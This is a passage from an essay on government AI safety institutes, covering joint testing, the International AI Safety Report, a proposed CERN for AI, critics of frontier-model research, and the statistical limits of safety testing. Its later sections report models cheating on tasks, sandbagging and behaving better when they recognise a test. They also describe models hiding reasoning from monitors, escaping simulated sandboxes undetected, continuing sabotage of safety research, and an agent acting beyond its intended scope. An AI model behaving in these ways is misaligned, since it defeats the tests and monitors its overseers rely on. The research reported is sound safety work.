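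The Canadian team, which graded the Farsi results, noticed that the agents often began a harmful task in both languages but finished it in English and got stuck partway in Farsi because they used the tools badly. A pass rate could not show this, and an English-speaking institute testing alone would probably have missed it. Poor tool use probably also explains some of the agents' apparent resistance to hidden instructions in Farsi. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it.

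Two other models also graded the same work, for comparison with the human graders. They disagreed with the human graders on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average, and were usually more lenient. One task told the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the model graders classified it as harmless. Disagreement was greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, where an institute without native speakers would be most tempted to use a model as the grader. The human graders also disagreed with one another, for example over whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

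Some teams changed parts of the test. South Korea varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and found no significant effect on Model A's safety. It also found that larger models generally passed more often than smaller ones, with one exception in the fraud tasks. France tried another model and rewrote the instructions for the model graders, because the original version required them to work out the type of task, which the testers already knew.

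The UK led a separate set of hacking tests, which it ran with Australia and the European Commission's AI Office. The tests used two open-weight models, Model E and Model F, and two collections of puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text. The choice of collection affected the results more than anything else the teams changed. Model E solved about two-thirds of the tasks in one collection and a tenth of those in the other. Raising the temperature made Model E worse and had little effect on Model F. The summary of key findings and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* both swap the two models' temperature results.

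Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million tokens to 5 million, produced almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues warned that this might not hold for more capable models. In 2026 AISI found that larger token limits did change its results considerably, which suggests that findings about test methods can go out of date almost as quickly as test scores.

The most useful finding was that the test environment itself was often at fault. One puzzle told agents to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults such as missing files or lost connections in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. The faults did not necessarily cause all those failures, since a better agent might have found a way around many of them. But a government that saw only the scores might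 have underestimated how dangerous both models were.

### The International AI Safety Report

Joint tests produce new evidence, while the International AI Safety Report brings together published research. Governments asked for it at the Bletchley summit in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and staff at AISI and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, run the secretariat. More than 30 people wrote the chapters of the 2026 edition and sent early drafts to specialists. A combined draft then went to senior scientists, companies, civil society groups and a panel with members nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The writers considered the comments but had the final say, and they made no policy recommendations.

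China nominated a member of the panel and the United States did not. The network includes the United States but not China, so neither body includes both of the countries that build most frontier models. The report can include China more easily because reviewing published research doesn't require anyone to reveal secrets.

Bengio and colleagues conclude in the 2026 edition that testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. Good test results do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. Safeguards have improved, but people can sometimes get round them by rewording a request or splitting it into small steps, so they favour several layers of protection. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing serious risks in 2025, but there is little evidence of how well such practices work.

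The slow process makes the report trustworthy but also means it is soon out of date. It came out in February 2026 and covers evidence from before December 2025. It estimated that agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Two months after it came out, Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 20-hour attack, in some of its attempts. The report is therefore a better guide to which methods work than to what the newest model can do. A UN scientific panel with a broader remit published a preliminary report in July 2026.

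### A CERN for AI

Some researchers want countries to go further and build a laboratory together. Their usual model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. About two dozen member states pay for it roughly in proportion to their national income, and each has one vote on its governing council.

The proposals vary widely in ambition. In 2023 Lewis Ho and colleagues, Bengio among them, suggested an international "AI Safety Project" that would give safety researchers computing power, engineers and access to advanced models. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, later proposed a laboratory that would build advanced, trustworthy AI as well as study it. The think tank put the cost at about €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, an annual average several times what CERN spends in a year. Countries could join at different levels, and programme leaders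 would have wide freedom over research, as they do at DARPA. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went furthest, proposing a multinational body that alone would be allowed to develop the most advanced AI.

The need for secrecy is a serious objection to the larger plans. CERN can publish its physics because its findings pose little security risk. A laboratory that held the weights of a frontier model would attract spies, and each new member state would bring more people who could leak the weights. Governments would also be reluctant to share classified knowledge about weapons, and private developers might not lend their models for fear of helping competitors.

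A shared laboratory could also take too long to set up. CERN's founders signed its convention in 1953, and its first accelerator started in 1957. An AI laboratory's original research plan could become useless in four years. Bengio and colleagues note that international coordination in general can mean long negotiations, limits on national sovereignty and less room to experiment with different rules. A new laboratory might also draw safety researchers away from the companies that have the newest models.

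A shared facility would also need a host country. The host would gain jobs and expertise, and its courts and police would have power over the building. It would also have to supply a great deal of electricity. Switzerland's neutrality helped CERN, but a neutral country may not have the spare power or chips for this facility. The United States has more of both, but China would find it hard to accept as the host.

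These objections are much weaker against a laboratory that does only open research on alignment. It would need less secrecy and fewer chips, which it could rent in several countries. It would also somewhat resemble the Alignment Project, which already combines British, Canadian and Australian public money without a treaty or a building. Supporters of a joint laboratory would have to show that a shared site and permanent staff add enough to justify the delay.

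### Germany, the G20 and the Manchester Compact

Cooperation has grown mainly through agreements between a few countries. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos had attracted interest abroad.

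Britain and Germany followed with a joint statement on 30 June. They agreed to share good practice in evaluation, including on cybersecurity, align research priorities and exchange expertise between their teams. The German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security* contains no promise to share unreleased models or confidential results, which may be what Germany needs most. Germany's institute began as a joint operation of the cybersecurity agency and the Federal Network Agency, both of which have enforcement powers. Pralle and colleagues warn that developers may hesitate to give secrets to an institute so close to regulators, even though its role is purely scientific.

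Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, wants a much wider agreement. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. On 30 November, after a letter from AISI warned that AI could outpace people's ability to control it, he called for a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
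2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Governments could require the openness and independent checks now. They could also sign up to the first guardrail as a goal, but nobody yet has a reliable way to guarantee it for very capable systems, so an inspector would not know what to accept as proof. AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, which may clarify what would count as proof.

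In September a White House official said the United States would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*). On 19 November Euronews reported the two presidents' opposing positions in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker, but a compact without the United States would leave out the country where most of the leading developers are based. Washington seems most likely to accept a voluntary agreement on testing standards that creates no new organisation, since it already works on such standards through the network.

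Burnham also offered to open AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). For a country with no testers of its own, this could be more useful than anything in the compact. Such a country could send staff to train in London, or ask AISI to test a model in the local language with local specialists. AISI would need more people to do this without neglecting its work for Britain, and it would need developers' permission to share confidential findings.

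The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the G20 leaders will not meet in Manchester until November 2027, and that Burnham has acknowledged the world cannot wait that long. AISI can start helping other countries well before then, because that part of the plan does not need the G20's consent.

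## The view that research on frontier models leaves out too many harms

Critics of the government programmes think too much effort goes into dangers that the next model may bring, and too little into systems that employers, police forces and public offices already use. Software can wrongly mark a warehouse worker for discipline, and a man can use an app to make a fake nude picture of a colleague. Neither harm requires one of the strongest models, so lending AISI's testers to every G20 country would do little for either victim.

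Few of these critics dismiss the larger dangers. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take both long-term and current risks seriously. But they object to letting extreme positions about superintelligence set the terms of the debate, because this makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for what AI does. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and defend this definition against the common habit of reserving the term for catastrophes. On their definition, a study of biased hiring software belongs in the same field as a study of bioweapons, and the two should compete for money on their merits.

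### The word "frontier"

Some of the criticism concerns the term "frontier AI" itself. Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, argues that people worried about existential risk promoted the term in 2023 and spread it through the British taskforce and the Bletchley summit. In Helfrich's account, it steers discussion towards speculative disasters and gives a flattering new name to large generative models that already cause psychological, social and environmental harm. Helfrich also objects that "frontier" evokes colonial conquest as well as pioneering, at a time when mostly American companies are imposing burdens on people in poorer countries.

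Schneier on Security's *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) makes a similar point from American history, when people used talk of new frontiers to justify grabbing land and exploiting those who lived on it. The essay traces "frontier AI" back to at least 2018, before the campaign Helfrich describes, although governments took up the term only in 2023. Making Science Public (2023), a blog on the language of science, found the new usage odd because the Oxford English Dictionary defines the adjective "frontier" as pioneering and innovative, while Anderljung and colleagues had attached it to danger.

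The companies did help choose the word "frontier". Some of their staff co-wrote that paper, and four developers put "Frontier" in the name of their industry body. The label is also good advertising, since a frontier developer is by definition one of the best. But it has also brought the companies legal duties, because California's SB 53 regulates "frontier" models by name. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, an online post by someone working in the field, recommends the term for discussions of the most advanced models at a given time, but warns that AI governance should cover more than those. That seems right. The more important criticism is about what the research covers, because a better word would not by itself get anyone to study hiring software.

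### Harm that appears in use

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, has made the best-known case against relying on tests of models. Its *Under the radar?* (2024) draws on a literature review and interviews with developers, testing companies, academics and campaigners. According to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, the institute found that evaluations are useful but cannot on their own establish that products built on a model are safe. The same model might draft poems in one product and sort benefit claims in another. A tester who has only the model doesn't know who will use it, whom its mistakes will affect, or whether anyone will notice them.

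Some arithmetic with face recognition shows how much depends on use. Suppose 50,000 people walk past a police camera, and 20 of them are on a watch list. The software recognises 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else:

18 correct alerts + about 50 false alerts = 68 alerts, of which about 26% are correct

If the police use the same software in a place where only two of the 50,000 people are on the list, it will still produce about 50 false alerts, so even if it identifies both, fewer than one alert in 25 will be correct. The software is as accurate as before, but an officer who trusts it will nearly always stop the wrong person. If false alerts are more common for one ethnic group, its members will be wrongly stopped more often. The harm also depends on whether the officer asks a question or makes an arrest. A laboratory test can measure the software's error rates, but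 finding out how often officers stop the wrong person, and what they do next, requires studying the police.

When ministers narrowed AISI's scope in February 2025, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected to the removal of bias from its remit, saying this risked leaving a range of harms to people and society unaddressed. AISI's methods partly answer the Ada Lovelace Institute's earlier criticism, because some of its studies look at people using a model, for example by comparing novices with and without a chatbot. But those studies measure how much a model would help somebody with bad intentions, while Birtwistle was concerned about ordinary organisations that use AI lawfully and still do damage.

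The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the argument further in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly even when the technology improves fast. They present this as the median outcome and admit that they may be wrong. Under that forecast, the most urgent risks include discrimination, worse working conditions, loss of trust and concentrated power, all of which can arise without an AI system escaping human control.

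For catastrophes, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from an attack or accident, whichever model caused it. One of their examples is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving up passwords. A model can't distinguish a criminal's request for a persuasive email from a marketing department's. Training it to refuse such requests would hinder marketers and barely slow criminals, who can use another model. Email filters, safer browsers and logins that need more than a password protect people whether a model or a human wrote the message. The essay also warns that trying to keep dangerous abilities within a few companies protects people only until somebody else builds or steals an equivalent model.

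*AI as Normal Technology* partly supports AISI's case, because it argues that governments should make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy, which means paying for evidence about risks. A follow-up essay in May 2026 argues against extraordinary government intervention. The Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) quotes a passage saying that "getting our policy act together is hard, but important", for other technologies as well as AI. Stephen Downes, a commentator who does not really agree with the essay, summarises its three objections to extraordinary interventions: they restrict activity because of harms that people only anticipate, they limit the freedom of people not directly responsible, and they bypass the normal processes of government. None of these objections applies to a public laboratory that tests a model with its developer's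 consent. They are reasons for caution about bans and licences, and someone could accept all three and still want AISI to have a large budget.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Events in 2026 support part of this reply. A hospital may take years to adopt a model because it has to buy software, train staff and satisfy regulators. A criminal faces none of these delays, so malicious use could spread much faster than ordinary use. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that AI agents have already broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. But faster progress doesn't weaken the case for resilience, because companies have a greater need for better networks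 when models improve quickly at hacking.

### What the human rights committee found

The critics' most official support in Britain came from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members sit in both Houses of Parliament. It took evidence from July 2025, held ten hearings and received more than 70 written submissions. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, concludes that British law does not protect people adequately from harms that AI already causes. The committee had heard about:

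- sexualised deepfake images of women and girls;
- the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people;
- software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause;
- cameras that scan and recognise people's faces in public without their consent.

People often don't know that AI has affected them, or can't find out how it reached its result. A worker who loses a shift because of a risk score may have nothing definite to appeal against. The Joint Committee on Human Rights also found that developers are far too free to pass legal liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations often have fewer resources and understand the systems less.

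Frontier testing, however good, would miss most of these harms. The committee divides AI into general models and machine-learning systems built for a single task, and a tool that scores prisoners or workers could easily be the second kind. Such a tool would fall below every compute threshold, and AISI would have no reason to ask for access to it before release.

The committee recognised that the government had taken important steps on some risks, especially to national security. A witness to its inquiry, however, said in evidence published by UK Parliament that ministers had a commitment on frontier models and a plan for wider use of AI, but little to reduce current risks. The government described the scope of its promised AI bill as "tomorrow's models, not today's".

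The committee's recommendations address both kinds of harm. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, reports that the 20 recommendations include bans on subliminal techniques and on software that infers emotions, and prior approval for high-risk systems. They would also prohibit very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including by evading human control. Members who spent a year on discrimination and privacy therefore came to share one of AISI's main worries. The government had two months to reply, but Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* states that the deadline passed without any commitments from ministers.

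### What the government programmes have taken in

AISI accepted the argument about use in principle while it was still called the AI Safety Institute. Its *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* told applicants that risks depend on both the model and the systems and infrastructure around it. Its *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* defines the subject as the broader risks to society from deploying AI, "beyond the capabilities of individual models".

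The programme that followed, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, made 20 awards of up to £200,000. According to the AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*, more than 300 groups applied. Over 150 outside reviewers narrowed these to a shortlist of 82, which an expert panel assessed before the institute made the final choice.

One of the 20 projects, PRIV-LOC, is about privacy. Researchers at Southampton, University College London and Queensland University of Technology set out to assess how well models that understand images can work out where someone took a photograph, and to reduce the risk. A stalker could use that ability on a holiday picture or a view from a bedroom window, even if the victim had removed the location data from the file. The request would look harmless, so it would be hard to make a model refuse in the right cases.

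In another project, Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham is designing ways to investigate and learn from AI incidents that affect whole systems. Airlines have long done this with accidents and near misses. An investigator looking into the case of the wrongly disciplined warehouse worker would ask who bought the software, what the manager thought a warning meant and why nobody checked it. The lessons would be useful whichever company's model was involved, so this work is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by resilience.

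Other grants cover training in AI risks for trade union members, AI in judicial decisions, and disinformation during emergencies. The range is wide for a small programme, but it leaves out many of the harms the human rights committee heard about. None of the 20 titles mentions discrimination, face recognition or sexual deepfakes. Several projects, including three on how AI agents compete or cooperate, concern systems that are not yet common.

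The sums are also modest. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported an initial £4 million, due to rise to £8.5 million. The initial amount would cover exactly twenty full-sized awards. The Alignment Project has nearly seven times that amount, although a good part comes from companies and other funders.

Outside the grants, AISI's work on criminal misuse has covered AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. This overlaps with the committee's concern about deepfakes but leaves out the many victims who are adults. The US government has moved further from the critics' position. In its 2025 Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the agency's framework for managing AI risks, though it also proposed helping courts deal with deepfaked evidence.

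### Persuasion and emotional support

AISI has done its most substantial research on everyday use under the heading of human influence. In December 2025, a team from AISI and several universities, including Hackenburg and Tappin, published *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* in *Science*. Across three experiments, 76,977 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the change with that in a control group. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

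Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and the right instructions up to 27%. These increases are relative, so if an ordinary model moved people by 8 points on a 100-point scale, a 51% improvement would raise that to about 12. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, made much less difference, and so did using a larger model. The most effective instruction was to fill replies with facts and evidence.

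The changes that made the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims may not be what persuaded people, because a model that makes many more claims in a few minutes may run out of true ones. Either way, a campaign that trained a chatbot only to win votes would probably make it mislead people more often, even if nobody had asked it to lie.

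The participants were paid, and someone who dislikes a party may never choose to spend ten minutes with its chatbot. The experiments therefore measure what happens once a conversation begins, and provide little evidence of how many elections such conversations could affect.

For the argument about frontier research, the most important result concerned a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B. Extra training made it about as persuasive as GPT-4o. It has 8 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, so its original training took roughly:

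6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 operations

That is less than a tenth of the European threshold. A government that looked only at models above the threshold would have missed this model, which was as persuasive as one of the best-known commercial models. AISI's own work therefore gives the critics a strong example.

AISI also asked a representative sample of 2,028 people in Britain whether they used AI for emotional support or company. Its Frontier AI Trends Report says that 33% had done so in the previous year, 8% did so every week and 4% every day. The sampling error on the first figure is about one percentage point. If the sample reflects Britain's roughly 55 million adults, more than 4 million people use AI this way each week. Most of them use general assistants such as ChatGPT, so this use isn't limited to companion apps.

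The survey counted users but didn't show whether they were harmed, and many may be better off for having something to talk to at night. AISI looked for signs of dependence in a large online forum for users of one companion service. When the service failed, people posted about anxiety, low mood and poor sleep. But people who join such a forum are likely to be unusually attached, and those who post during a failure even more so. To find out whether such use does harm, researchers would have to follow ordinary users for months and compare them with similar people who don't use AI. This would be slow but fairly cheap, and companies have little reason to pay for it.

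### Why defenders would stay with the frontier

Defenders of the present programmes accept that these harms are real but think other public bodies should deal with most of them. Britain has regulators for data protection and online content, an equality commission and a workplace safety inspectorate. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a government witness said that existing law applies to a decision whether AI or an older statistical method produced it, and that AISI complements the regulators by understanding models in depth before their release. Nobody else in government tests whether a new model can help someone make a virus. If AISI spread its staff across every kind of harm, the rarest and largest harms could be left without specialists.

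*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that society is likely to be least prepared for what frontier models can do, and that only a few firms build them, so a government needs relatively little capacity to keep up. Abilities also spread to open-weight models within months, so testing an expensive model helps predict what almost anyone could soon download.

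Both replies are strongest for hacking and biology. Test scores from the best model give defenders some months to prepare, and even one successful biological attack could be too many. The replies are weaker for harms that don't depend on the most capable models. AISI won't learn about the harms of prisoner profiling by testing the next GPT, for example. Regulators are formally responsible for such harms, but the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) points out that they lack the power to test AI systems before release and that the law they apply has gaps. Making a regulator responsible for discrimination also doesn't provide a laboratory that can work out how to detect it.

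There is better evidence on the complaint that talk of catastrophe distracts people. Hoes and Gilardi tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about bias or misinformation. They remained more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. People may therefore be able to worry more about both, but research budgets and staff time are limited. An engineer who spends a week building a cyber range can't spend that week studying payroll software. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar defends looking ahead but limits it to possible futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they know now, a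 limit that would suit funders too.

### How to tell if the balance is wrong

A usual way to compare rare disasters with common harms is to multiply the chance of each by its cost:

expected yearly loss = chance in a year × cost if it happens

A disaster that would cost £100 billion and has a one in 1,000 chance of happening this year has an expected loss of £100 million. That equals the loss if AI systems cost 100,000 people £1,000 each. But the chance of the disaster might be anywhere from one in 100,000 to one in 100, which would put the expected loss anywhere from £1 million to £1 billion, so a funder could use expected loss to justify almost any division of the money. Expected loss also doesn't measure how much harm the next pound of research would prevent, which is what a funder most needs to know.

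Evidence on that is easier to get. Suppose investigators recorded serious AI incidents for two years and found that most of the deaths, financial losses and unlawful decisions came from narrow tools or old models. If regulators also said they could have prevented many of these incidents with better tests or methods, money should move towards systems in use. It should also move that way if developers and network defenders took the same precautions whether or not AISI had tested a model.

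The spread of open-weight models will be another test of this view. If models with the cyber skills of spring 2026's frontier models are free to download for a year and criminals do little with them, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about slow adoption, at least for crime. A wave of attacks would justify the early warnings, but it would also suggest that more of the money should have gone into repairing networks. Signs of too little research on frontier models would include a dangerous ability appearing in a cheap model before any government had tested for it, or AISI turning down access to important new models because its staff were busy elsewhere.

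AISI funded 20 of the 82 shortlisted proposals for systemic safety, or about 24%, compared with 60 of 101 in the first round of the Alignment Project, or about 59%. The two shortlists may have had different standards. But if reviewers thought many of the 62 rejected systemic safety proposals were as good as the alignment projects that AISI funded, the next few million pounds would probably do more good in systemic safety than in alignment.

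## Whether testing can show that a model is safe

How governments should divide their money between testing and remedies depends partly on what a good test result means. A bad result is easier to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra showed that it could break through the simulated network Zero Energy by doing so, and one success would have been enough to prove it. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the same network proved much less, because a model can also fail when it has too little time or poor instructions.

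Testing how a model will behave is harder still. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* contrasts capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, with alignment evaluations, which have to determine whether it will misbehave given the opportunity. AISI describes alignment evaluations as "still nascent". A model might do something harmful in only one task out of ten thousand, so a tester who has seen only good behaviour still has to estimate how common harmful behaviour could be.

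### What 300 clean runs rule out

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of its runs, and the runs are independent of each other. The chance of n clean runs in a row is:

(1 − p)^n

The tester wants to know the largest p that a clean record leaves reasonably possible. By convention, this is the value of p at which a clean record would still occur 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

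95% upper limit on p ≈ 3/n

With 300 clean runs, a tester can rule out only failure rates above 1%. If people gave a model a million tasks a day, a failure rate just under 1% would mean nearly 10,000 failures daily. To show that the rate was below one in a million, the tester would need 3 million clean runs. Those would cost about $500 million at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy. Short tests are far cheaper, but they are less like the long tasks in which agents have caused trouble.

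The formula also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If the people or models marking the runs catch only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n, so the failure rate could still be as high as 2% after 300 apparently clean runs.

A larger budget would not overcome all this, because test runs are not a fair sample of real use. Testers can only write the scenarios they think of, and repeating a scenario gives a more precise failure rate for that scenario alone. Suppose a model does something harmful in a fifth of the cases where two of its instructions conflict in a particular way, and that such a conflict comes up in one real task in 1,000. It would then take about 200 harmful actions per million tasks. Testers whose scenarios don't include the conflict will not find this problem, whether they do 300 runs or 3 million.

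Real users also behave differently from testers. Some search for requests that the model handles badly, and companies connect a model to new tools long after testing ends. Tests can also overstate the risk, since AISI often tests with safeguards switched off and may find failures that the public product would prevent.

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously attempted to sabotage AI safety research in its tests. AISI called this its most encouraging finding, but said it was not enough to conclude that models would never undermine safety work in real conditions. It had tried only a limited number of scenarios, and it could not rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested. When sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview continued it at roughly twice the rate of Opus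 4.6, so the result on spontaneous sabotage alone gives too favourable a view of the model.

### Tests that miss what a model can do

A capability score is only a lower limit, because better elicitation can raise it, and nobody knows how much higher the model's true ability is. After release, thousands of people will try instructions and tools that the testers did not, and some will train open-weight models further. So a government that declares an ability absent is predicting that none of these people will get much better results from the model than its own staff did in the days before release.

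Even measurements of whether models recognise tests have this problem. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), a group that included two AISI researchers, found in *EvalDetectBench* that questions which worked well for one model could work little better than chance for another. They now choose the questions separately for each model. A tester who used the same questions for every model could easily conclude that a model was unaware of being tested when the questions were just badly chosen for it.

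A model might also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and extra effort by the tester may then not help much. UK AISI has used an auditing game to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging. In an auditing game, researchers look for a problem that other researchers may have planted in a model. This is a sensible way to check a detection method because the researchers who set up the game know the right answer, which nobody knows for an ordinary new model.

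### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is probably testing it. To measure it, Li and colleagues collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models whether each record came from a test. Their main score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each family of closed models, the newest one did best.

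A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested unless asked. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

In the worst case, the model always behaves well when it has considered that it may be in a test, and only the other 4% of runs show how it would act in ordinary work. A set of 300 clean runs would then contain about 12 informative ones, for which the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 22%, compared with 1% for 300. The real position is probably better, because a model that considers it may be in a test is not necessarily sure of it. Some models also suspect a simulation during real use, in which case their caution might carry over.

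Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who found a compliance gap of more than 1% in only five of 25 models, and Knecht and colleagues, who found that voicing awareness of a test had limited effect on what models did. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals associated with awareness and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. Such experiments are stronger evidence of cause and effect than a correlation between what models write and what they do.

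The newest models may also differ from those in the older studies. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a quick experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 had an obvious opportunity to cheat on a task and did so in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. In tasks without such an obvious opportunity, Fable 5.2 seemed to lie and exploit weak marking about as much as Claude Opus 5.5. The author calls the work very tentative, and the result concerns one line in one task, but a test that included that line would have made Fable 5.2 look much more honest than it was.

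Some evaluators have already stopped trusting their results for particular models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's output too often mentioned that it was being tested. Chow (2026) reported in June, in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

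Evaluators could try to make tests more realistic, but this is difficult. UK AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox, a sealed environment for running software safely, and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was. Li and colleagues' method can score each test by how easily models detect it, so that evaluators know which tests to rebuild first. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, adds that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless researchers specify which kind of awareness they measured.

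### Reasoning that testers can no longer see

Current models write out much of their reasoning before they act, which is why testers know as much as they do about evaluation awareness. An evaluator reading that text may find a plan to cheat or a remark that the situation looks staged. Developers also rely on this written reasoning after release, when they use one model to monitor another.

In May 2026, an AISI report based on 25 interviews with experts warned that this kind of oversight could deteriorate. By December, AISI had results from its own tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concluded that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

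One of their measures is how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The best result from any model tested earlier was about six minutes. This does not show that GPT-6 Astra conceals plans. But a model that can solve such problems without writing anything may also be able to recognise a test without writing that down. If so, a transcript with no mention of testing is no longer good evidence that the model took the situation to be real.

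AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures on how often anything similar happens in normal use, without explicit instructions.

In another experiment, AISI told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused. If it attempted an escape in all the others, undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. AISI had turned the model's safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. A newer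 model, which AISI identified only by the code name Derwent, had a rate of 32%.

Monitors still catch a good deal, but an evaluator who uses one to mark test runs has to allow for what it misses. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are "poorly understood". Until researchers know how often a monitor misses a given model's failures, they can't say how much to raise the upper limit on those failures.

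### The July 2026 incident

AISI's most instructive evidence on alignment came from a test meant to measure hacking ability. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two simulated networks, in which seven models made a total of 122 attempts at a cyber challenge. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet to approach real people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope.

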